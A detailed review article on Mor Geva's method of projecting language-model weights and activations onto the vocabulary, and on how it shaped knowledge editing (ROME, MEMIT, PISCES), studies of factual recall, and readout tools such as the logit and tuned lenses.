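# Mor Geva's work on projecting language models onto their vocabulary, and its influence on interpretability

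## What is vocabulary projection, and what did Geva's group find with it?

Vocabulary projection is a method for interpreting language models. It takes a vector from inside a model, scores it against every word and word fragment the model can output, and lists the ones that score highest. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, one vector of 768 numbers gives a list that includes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

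Mor Geva led the early work on reading feed-forward weights this way. She is an assistant professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University and a visiting researcher at Google Research, according to the university's profile page *Dr. Mor Geva*. Her co-authors on the three papers that established the approach between 2020 and 2022 include Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant, Omer Levy, Avi Caciularu, Yoav Goldberg and Guy Dar.

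These papers contain two claims that later writers often merge. The first is that part of the model acts as a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the input triggers a stored response. The second is that people can read the stored response as a list of words. The first could be true without the second, since a memory might hold its contents in a form that matches no words. The evidence for the two claims also differs in kind and strength.

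### From a transformer's parts to a word list

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

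Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Most research on transformers had nevertheless gone into attention, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They began from a way of writing the layer's computation. A feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function f between them. Call the rows of the first matrix k₁, k₂ and so on, and the matching rows of the second v₁, v₂ and so on. Leaving out bias terms, the output for an input x is

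FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Each index i refers to one neuron. Its key vector kᵢ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and the neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by the activation mᵢ, to the residual stream. Earlier "neural memory" networks had almost the same form, except that they normalised the activations with a softmax. This key-value description applies to any feed-forward layer, even an untrained one, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model's keys respond to patterns that a person would recognise.

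Current models such as Llama-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 use a slightly different layer, in which each neuron has two input vectors and its activation is the product of their two responses. The output is still the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its activation (*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, 2025).

The step to words depends on the unembedding matrix being linear. Call the matrix U. If the residual stream before the feed-forward layer is x, the token scores after it are

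U(x + m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ) = Ux + m₁(Uv₁) + … + mₙ(Uvₙ).

Every neuron therefore contributes separately to the scores. The vector Uvᵢ has one entry per vocabulary token, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model. Sorting its entries gives the word list. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call each entry of Uvᵢ a static score, because it is the same for every input, and mᵢ the dynamic coefficient, because it depends on the input.

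Suppose two tokens start out equally likely, and a value vector gives the first a static score of 2 and the second a score of −1. The neuron's coefficient on the current input multiplies these scores, so a coefficient of 0.5 adds 1 to the first token's score and subtracts 0.5 from the second's. Since softmax exponentiates scores, the first token becomes e¹ / e^(−0.5) = e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as the second. With a coefficient of 1, it would be e³, or about 20, times as likely. A negative coefficient, which GPT-2's activation function allows, would make the second token more likely than the first, so a neuron does not always promote the tokens at the top of its list.

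This derivation has two limits. First, many models, including GPT-2, normalise the residual stream before unembedding it, and normalisation is not linear. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested how much this matters by projecting GPT-2's value vectors with and without the normalisation. The two lists of 30 top tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average, while a comparison with random vectors gave almost no overlap. Second, the equation gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped right after the layer in question. In a real run, later layers process the altered stream and add to it, and a static score leaves out those additions.

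The same multiplication also works on the residual stream. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist published that version in August 2020 as the "logit lens", and Geva's first paper appeared that December.

### Keys and values in a 16-layer model

Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a single model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million tokens. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all, and they sampled 160 of them, ten from each layer. They measured each sampled neuron's activation on every sentence in the training set, and on every opening part of each sentence, and kept the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

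The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the retrieved texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, usually a shared last word. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, the patterns were more often topical, and a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that shared no particular wording. In a test without annotators, deleting the last token of a text changed the activations more than deleting the first, but this effect shrank in the upper layers, consistent with the students' findings.

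This is good evidence that keys respond to something regular, though three matches in 25 is a lenient threshold. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found clear patterns much less often in a newer model. One annotator examined 50 neurons from the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with ten top texts for each, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of them. The annotator had to place each neuron in a single category, which was probably a stricter standard, so the gap between the two studies cannot all come from the models. The neurons also did about as well as features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network meant to split activations into cleaner parts. The same annotator saw no clear pattern in 35 of 50 such features.

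The 2020 team projected every value vector onto the vocabulary and took the top token. They then checked whether that token was the actual next word in the text that most strongly activated the same neuron's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The agreement rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of roughly 270,000.

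The very large ratio between those figures somewhat overstates the result. A few common words follow a large share of all texts, so a baseline that guessed frequent words would be harder to beat than one that guesses uniformly. But the test is also strict, because it requires an exact match between one word and one example. Geva's group also tried a looser test on the 100 value vectors whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the corresponding key's top 50 texts continued with the predicted word. Some matches were close to a stored phrase. One vector's top token was "part", and 92% of its key's top 50 texts continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Another vector predicted "jail", which was correct for 4% of its key's top 50 texts.

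Projecting a value vector from layer 3 with the matrix that belongs after layer 16 assumes that all layers work in the same embedding space. The authors wrote that they assumed this "naïvely", and suggested that it might not hold for the lower layers, which would explain the near-zero agreement there. Six years later, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this assumption as the chief limitation of vocabulary projection.

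The 2020 paper also examined how single neurons combine to produce a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any individual neuron. When a feed-forward layer changed the leading candidate in the residual stream, the new leader was rarely the layer's own top token and more often a compromise between the layer and the stream. Each neuron is one of hundreds making small contributions, so its word list alone seldom predicts the outcome.

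### Concepts instead of next words

In the 2022 paper, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked whether a value vector's 30 top tokens have something in common, a looser test than the earlier one of whether the vector predicts the right next word. They used the same 16-layer model, now called WikiLM, and the 12-layer version of GPT-2, and sampled ten value vectors per layer. Annotators marked any theme that at least four of the 30 tokens shared. The work was slow, at 8.5 minutes per vector, because the lists come without context and contain rare words and word fragments.

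People are good at finding themes in random lists, so as a control, the team also had annotators annotate the top tokens of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top tokens that fitted a concept | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, not counting stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

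In both models, annotators matched more than twice as large a share of top tokens to a concept for real vectors as for random ones. The kinds of concept also differed. WikiLM's vocabulary is full of personal and place names, for which annotators had a special category. They found no semantic or grammatical themes in WikiLM's random vectors, so names must account for the entire 22.7%. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to a semantic concept, against 4% for the random ones. Still, well over half of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept. Geva's group thinks annotators missed some concepts, which is plausible but untested.

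The last two rows of the table show that single neurons were clearly a better unit of analysis than the whole layer, though they may not be the best one. A layer's actual output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Of the top tokens in these outputs that fitted any concept, half in WikiLM and about three quarters in GPT-2 were only stopwords (words like "the") or punctuation. Without those, the whole-layer output is less readable than the random vectors.

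The two papers appear to conflict, since the 2020 paper found nothing legible in the lower layers of WikiLM, while annotators in the 2022 paper found concepts in every layer of the same model. Their tests differ enough to explain this, because a vector can favour a family of related words without ranking the correct next word first. Later measurements suggest that depth does matter. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly a few extreme scores dominate each value vector's projection in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This dominance was absent before training, rose sharply early in training, and ended up strongest in the middle and final layers.

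Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also looked at how these contributions change a prediction. They followed the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of WikiLM and of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place in GPT-2 and stayed there, the highest score it received from any of the ten averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a token dropped out of first place, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean score was close to zero. They concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a leading candidate usually loses its place because other tokens overtake it. The last few layers were an exception, with some strongly negative scores.

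In the first of two practical tests, Geva's group searched GPT-2's word lists for value vectors with top tokens such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", picked ten by hand in under five minutes, and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Self-debiasing, a competing method, lowered it to 37.2%, and a filter for banned words to 46.9%. Text prediction became somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3. For comparison, the group also raised the coefficients of ten vectors drawn at random from those whose word lists an automatic toxicity grader had rated harmless. This lowered the toxic share only to 52.7%. The content of the hand-picked lists therefore made a difference, which is causal evidence for legibility that annotation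 alone cannot supply.

The second test was about saving computation. The leading token in the residual stream is often already the final answer several layers before the end, so the model could stop there. Geva's group sorted value vectors into clusters and used the most active clusters to predict when the model could stop. On WikiLM, this rule saved 20% of the layers on average, and the early answer matched the full model's 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did about as well, saving 18.8% to 19.4% of the layers at 92.9% to 94.4% accuracy. This result is sometimes cited alongside the toxicity result, but it supports a different claim. Because the rule never uses a neuron's word list, its success shows that individual neurons carry usable information about the state of the prediction, but not whether people can read those neurons.

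### Extending projection to the other weights

Value vectors are easy to project because the model adds them directly to the residual stream, which it later unembeds. Key vectors and attention weights read from the stream instead, and the model never multiplies them by the unembedding matrix. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues proposed a way to project these as well. They worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 345 million parameters.

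Their argument starts from the inner product h · k between a residual stream vector h and a key k. Let L be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that LU is the identity. Then

h · k = (Uh) · (Lᵀk).

The left factor, Uh, is the stream's list of token scores. If that list is meaningful, then Lᵀk should be too, as the list of the key's weights on those tokens. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of U for L, rather than the more obvious pseudo-inverse, which is the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square. With the transpose, the key's projection becomes Uk, the same operation as for values.

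The transpose is not a true inverse, but it is preferred because people read only the top of a list, and the few largest entries of a vector projected with the pseudo-inverse represent the whole vector poorly. The authors tested this on random vectors by keeping only the top 1,000 entries of each projection and checking how well the truncated lists reproduced the original inner products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10, though the transpose becomes a worse approximation as the lists grow longer. The transpose also makes intuitive sense because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and unembed the output, so Uk measures how strongly each token's own embedding would activate the neuron.

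For attention, Geva's group multiplied together the two matrices that determine what a head (one of the parallel units of attention in a layer) copies from one position to another. Projecting both sides of the product onto the vocabulary gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. One head in layer 21 pairs "Hug" with "Hughes" and "McC" with "McCain", while others appear to involve gender or geography. These examples show that some heads are readable, but not how common such heads are, because the group selected them by hand from 384. In the feed-forward layers, a neuron's key and value shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of cases, though matched keys and values overlapped more than mismatched ones.

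In another experiment, Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Changes to the keys and most of the attention matrices often projected to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Changes to the value vectors and the attention output matrix did not, even though projection is most directly justified for these weights. They called this curious but did not pursue it further.

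If projected weights describe a model in terms of its vocabulary, projection should make two models with the same vocabulary comparable. Geva's group tested this on pairs of BERT models, an older type of transformer, that differed only in their random starting point. They correlated the projected weights of every layer in one model with those of every layer in the other, then used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. Layers tended to pair with their counterparts, layer 1 with layer 1 and so on, whereas without projection the matching looked random. The theory does not strictly cover BERT, because its output stage is not linear, but the method still worked. This result is the hardest in the paper to attribute to selective reading, since no person had to interpret a word list.

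The final test was more ambitious and less successful. Dar and colleagues took residual stream vectors from GPT-2 medium, converted them to token scores, and then used the pseudo-inverse to convert those scores into the vector space of a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained on film reviews. They fed the resulting vectors to the smaller model's last three layers. This method, which they call stitching, involves no further training. Three of 11 random seeds produced a classifier that was right about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The other eight did not clearly beat guessing. Dar and colleagues had suggested that their view, taken to the extreme, implies a single space, fixed by the tokenizer alone, in which the parameters of different transformers can be compared. The three successes are hard to dismiss as chance, but they are not enough to support that idea in its literal form.

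## What did ROME, MEMIT and studies of factual recall take from this work?

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it states a different fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Two of the most popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, appeared in 2022. Both change the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, which holds the value vectors. They build on the idea from Geva's work that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, but neither method projects anything onto the vocabulary. Projection became important to research on facts in 2023, when Geva used it to measure how a model retrieves them.

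### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first asked which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run. The amount by which this raises the probability of "Seattle" is the state's indirect effect.

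Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this information to the last token.

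To test this, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They cite Geva's 2020 paper for the key-value account, but model the layer's second matrix as a "linear associative memory", an idea from the 1970s, and note that this "differs from Geva et al.'s per-neuron view". In Geva's account, each neuron has its own key and value. In ROME, a key k is the list of all the layer's activations, m₁ to mₙ (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and its value is the layer's whole output, Wk, where the columns of W are the neurons' value vectors.

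To insert a new key k\* with a new value v\*, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the squared change to the outputs for other keys as small as possible. In Geva's terms, the edit adds some multiple of the same vector Λ to each neuron's value vector, so the new fact is not stored in any one neuron.

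To compute the key k\*, the researchers place the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the layer's activations at the name's last token. They then optimise the output vector v\* to make the model predict the new answer. A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle, for example, as a tower.

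A vocabulary readout could have helped at this step. If feed-forward layers store answers as words, an editing method could write the embedding of "Paris" directly into the value vectors. An earlier method by Dai and colleagues did roughly that for a few "knowledge neurons" per fact, but it performed poorly when Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL. They used CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability.

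| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same, with the prompt rephrased | Old answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron method's low score does not refute the idea of reading neurons by projecting them onto the vocabulary, because the method may have picked the wrong neurons. But ROME's success is evidence only for the account of MLP layers as key-value memories, because its optimisation would work equally well if the value vector it finds, v\*, projected to meaningless tokens.

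### From one edit to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that when ROME was applied repeatedly to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ROME's performance began to degrade at 32 edits. The paper introduces an alternative, MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown that feed-forward outputs matter most.

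For each fact, gradient descent first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8, at the subject's last token. MEMIT then works upward from layer 3. That layer supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because the change alters the inputs to the layers above. Within a layer, the change to the weights is

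Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ represents the old keys. ROME forces the new value to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed that this is the main difference between the two objectives. When they limited both methods to one edit in one layer of GPT-J, both scored 92.3 overall.

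After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more likely than the old in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were rephrased. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on both measures, which is chance level. Meng and colleagues cite Geva's 2020 paper and the 2022 paper on concepts for the key-value account. They also cite the paper by Dar and colleagues on projecting weights as one of the efforts to understand models' internals that they build on, but MEMIT does not use that projection in any step.

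Inserting 10,000 facts in one batch is different from editing a model repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times in sequence. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit would wreck the model. These "disabling edits" left the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. MEMIT showed the same gradual decline followed by sudden failure.

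Gupta and colleagues used a more stable version of ROME, r-ROME, which they say does not cause the sudden collapse. The gradual forgetting remains, and it is harder to reconcile with the idea of a memory whose entries an editor can replace one by one.

### Do these edits change what a model knows?

According to the "knowledge neuron thesis", models recall facts from feed-forward weights much as one looks up an entry in memory, so editing those weights can control the facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the thesis to Geva's 2020 paper but attribute the stronger claim, that the stored patterns are knowledge, to Dai and colleagues. They call the thesis an oversimplification at best.

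Their first argument is that grammar localises as well as facts do. Using Dai's search method on BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns without requiring one. So the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off these neurons reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases.

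Niu and colleagues also use ROME's edits to argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain".

The Rome example is a weak objection, because Meng and colleagues had already stated that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The key comes from the word "Canada", so a prompt that begins with "Rome" should not be expected to activate it. The toothache example is a stronger objection, because CounterFact's rephrased prompts keep the subject's exact wording. ROME's score of 96.4% therefore does not show that an edit still works when the prompt uses another name for the subject. Whether such an association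 counts as knowledge depends on the definition, but it is clearly narrower than a person's belief. The criticism barely affects Geva's original claim, which was about patterns in text.

### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their account by showing that, on average, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they measured how much restoring the feed-forward outputs at each layer recovered the answer and how well a ROME edit worked at that layer, then compared the two.

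Causal tracing results and edit success were essentially unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded so often in every layer but the last that there was little variation left to explain, but the result also held for other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, with noise added to the subject, tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

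They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. The ROME paper contains a similar conjecture, that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. This would explain why edits can work well in layers where causal tracing finds little. But it would also make successful edits weaker evidence of where the model had stored the original fact. Causal tracing still gave a useful result about token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

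Hase and colleagues concluded more broadly that understanding a mechanism better may not always help change a model's behaviour. Niu and colleagues agreed with Hase and colleagues' reassessment of tracing but rejected this conclusion. In their view, researchers need a fuller account of the mechanism, one that includes attention.

### How a model retrieves a fact

This mismatch between tracing and editing motivated *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They asked how a fact reaches the output, rather than where a model stores it. They studied about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

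A fact can reach the last token only through attention, so the researchers used attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens for several consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 XL). Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the drop is unrelated to factual recall, because these models depend heavily on the first token, whatever it is. When the researchers left the first token visible, blocking the rest of the subject still lowered the probability by up to 40%, and the relation's effect still peaked in earlier layers than the subject's.

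From these and further experiments they derived three steps:

1. **Enriching the subject.** Feed-forward layers in the lower part of the model add related information at the subject's last token, here "Music". In layer 20, one of the neurons that contributed most there has "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" among its top tokens.
2. **Passing on the relation.** The last token of the prompt takes in the relation. In this example, the word "owned" influences the answer mainly through the first few layers.
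3. **Extracting the answer.** In the upper layers, attention at the last token draws "Apple" out of the enriched subject.

Attention knockout supports the order of these steps without using vocabulary projection, but the evidence for what the vectors contain in the first and third steps comes from projection. For the first step, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at the subject's last token and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off ten early attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

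For the third step, they projected each attention layer's output at the last token. For 68.2% of the prompts, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with only 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The answer's average rank in the subject's list was about 1,000, so attention had picked it out from many candidates.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection is only approximate, especially in early layers, and that this could explain why the share of related words rises with depth. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because the share keeps rising in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. The switching-off experiment is stronger evidence because it compares word lists from the same layer, so differences between layers cannot explain the result.

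The study also suggests that some facts are stored partly in attention weights, not only in feed-forward layers. Using the method of Dar and colleagues, the researchers projected the weights of attention heads onto the vocabulary and checked whether any head linked a token of the subject to the answer. They found such a head in 30.2% of the cases where attention had extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% for GPT-J. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". The balance between attention and feed-forward layers may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but places factual associations more in attention for models based on Qwen.

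### Erasing whole concepts

Recent work from Geva's group has moved from replacing single facts to removing everything a model knows about a topic, such as Harry Potter or uranium. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced PISCES, an editor that, unlike ROME and MEMIT, depends on vocabulary projection.

Because a single neuron often mixes several concepts, PISCES first uses a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's output into many features, each with its own vector. It projects these feature vectors, rather than the value vectors, onto the vocabulary and selects features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly concern the target concept. A person then checks the selection. To erase the concept, PISCES finds value vectors that strongly contain the selected features, sets those features to negative values and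 uses the autoencoder to rebuild the vectors.

The more closely the selected features' word lists matched the concept, the less the model could answer about it after the edit (a correlation of −0.72). PISCES did well on baseball and golf, and worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no clear features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that projection is less reliable in early layers, so the method may miss features there.

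The tests covered 11 concepts and measured accuracy as a share of the original model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES cut accuracy to 7.7% on the erased concept and kept 87.6% on similar topics. MEMIT left 24.5% on the erased concept and 58.7% on similar topics. AlphaEdit, a newer fact editor, left 73.6% on the erased concept. Fact editors are poorly suited to erasing concepts because they have to list and change every fact separately.

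A harder test retrains the model on texts about the concept that do not contain the test answers, to see whether the knowledge returns. Accuracy rose to 65.4% when PISCES had removed the knowledge, and to about 100% when MEMIT had. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 51.5% and 52.1%. But MEMIT had also reduced that model's score on a general knowledge test to 56.9% of its original level, so the model may have relearned less simply because it was damaged.

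Erased knowledge may come back partly because feed-forward layers are not the only place that holds it. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) introduced EMBER, which also edits the embeddings of tokens closely tied to the concept. EMBER finds directions that small groups of token embeddings share, so identifying the words a direction concerns requires no projection. They combined EMBER with feed-forward editing in Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model on the erased topic. It answered 35% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods and 25% for guessing.

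## How do the logit lens, the tuned lens and later readout tools relate to Geva's work?

The logit lens came before Geva's first paper, and most later lenses derive from it. Geva's group applied the same projection to weights instead of activations, tested it with annotators and later built several readout tools. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, draws on both lines of work.

### The order of events

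In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix after every layer. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the first layers often produced nonsense, and the next ones produced plausible but wrong words. By the middle of the model, the final answer was usually among the leading candidates. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

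Nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere, and course notes from the lab of David Bau, a co-author of ROME, call the logit lens post the first attempt of its kind. Geva's first paper, from 2020, also projects the residual stream but does not cite the post. The 2022 paper on concepts credits that step to the 2020 paper. The projection takes only one matrix multiplication, so Geva's group may well have thought of it independently.

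The distinctive contribution of Geva's group was to project weights onto the vocabulary, which produces word lists that do not depend on any one text. The group also gathered more systematic evidence, using annotators and random controls, whereas the logit lens post had relied on plots of example passages.

### Coordinate mismatch and the tuned lens

Nostalgebraist also asked why the trick works. A model could rotate the residual stream at every layer and have the next layer compensate for the rotation. This would not change its predictions, but unembedding an intermediate vector would give nonsense. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

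Some models depart from these tendencies. In those models, a direction may mean one thing at an early layer and another at the output, a problem known as coordinate mismatch. Geva's group raised the same worry in 2020 about projecting value vectors from lower layers.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) studied the logit lens's flaws and proposed a correction in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the flaws they found. Residual streams differ more in their patterns of variation the more layers separate them. Logit lens readouts also favour certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

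The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. If h is the residual stream after that layer, the readout is

softmax(U norm(Ah + b)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation, U is the unembedding matrix, and the matrix A and vector b belong to the layer. Belrose and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and train only A and b, so that the readout comes as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model's own predictions serve as the target, so the method needs no labelled data. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens, with more reliable and less biased readouts.

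This training objective rewards accurate predictions of the output, whatever they are based on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, examined a tuned lens trained on one of the company's Claude models. In the first third of the layers, A was close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and nearly all of the improvement over the logit lens came from b. Because b is the same for every input, the better predictions at those layers revealed nothing about what the model was processing.

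### Readout tools from Geva's group

In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, including Geva, addressed coordinate mismatch differently. They used linear regression to fit a matrix that maps the residual stream at one layer to the stream at a later layer, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the final probabilities. These "linear shortcuts" let a model stop early with less loss of accuracy than reading the stream directly. When the aim was to keep 95% of the accuracy, they saved a further 7.9% of GPT-2's layers and 5.4% of BERT's.

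*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to describe a vector in sentences, which can express more than a list of tokens. The researchers copy a vector from one prompt into a placeholder in another, for example at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. The model then continues the text with a description of what the vector represents. They also corrected errors on two-step questions by moving the vector for the intermediate answer to where the model uses it for the second step, which raised accuracy from about 20% to 50%. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods which produce free text need more compute than lenses and may give descriptions that have no basis in the activations.

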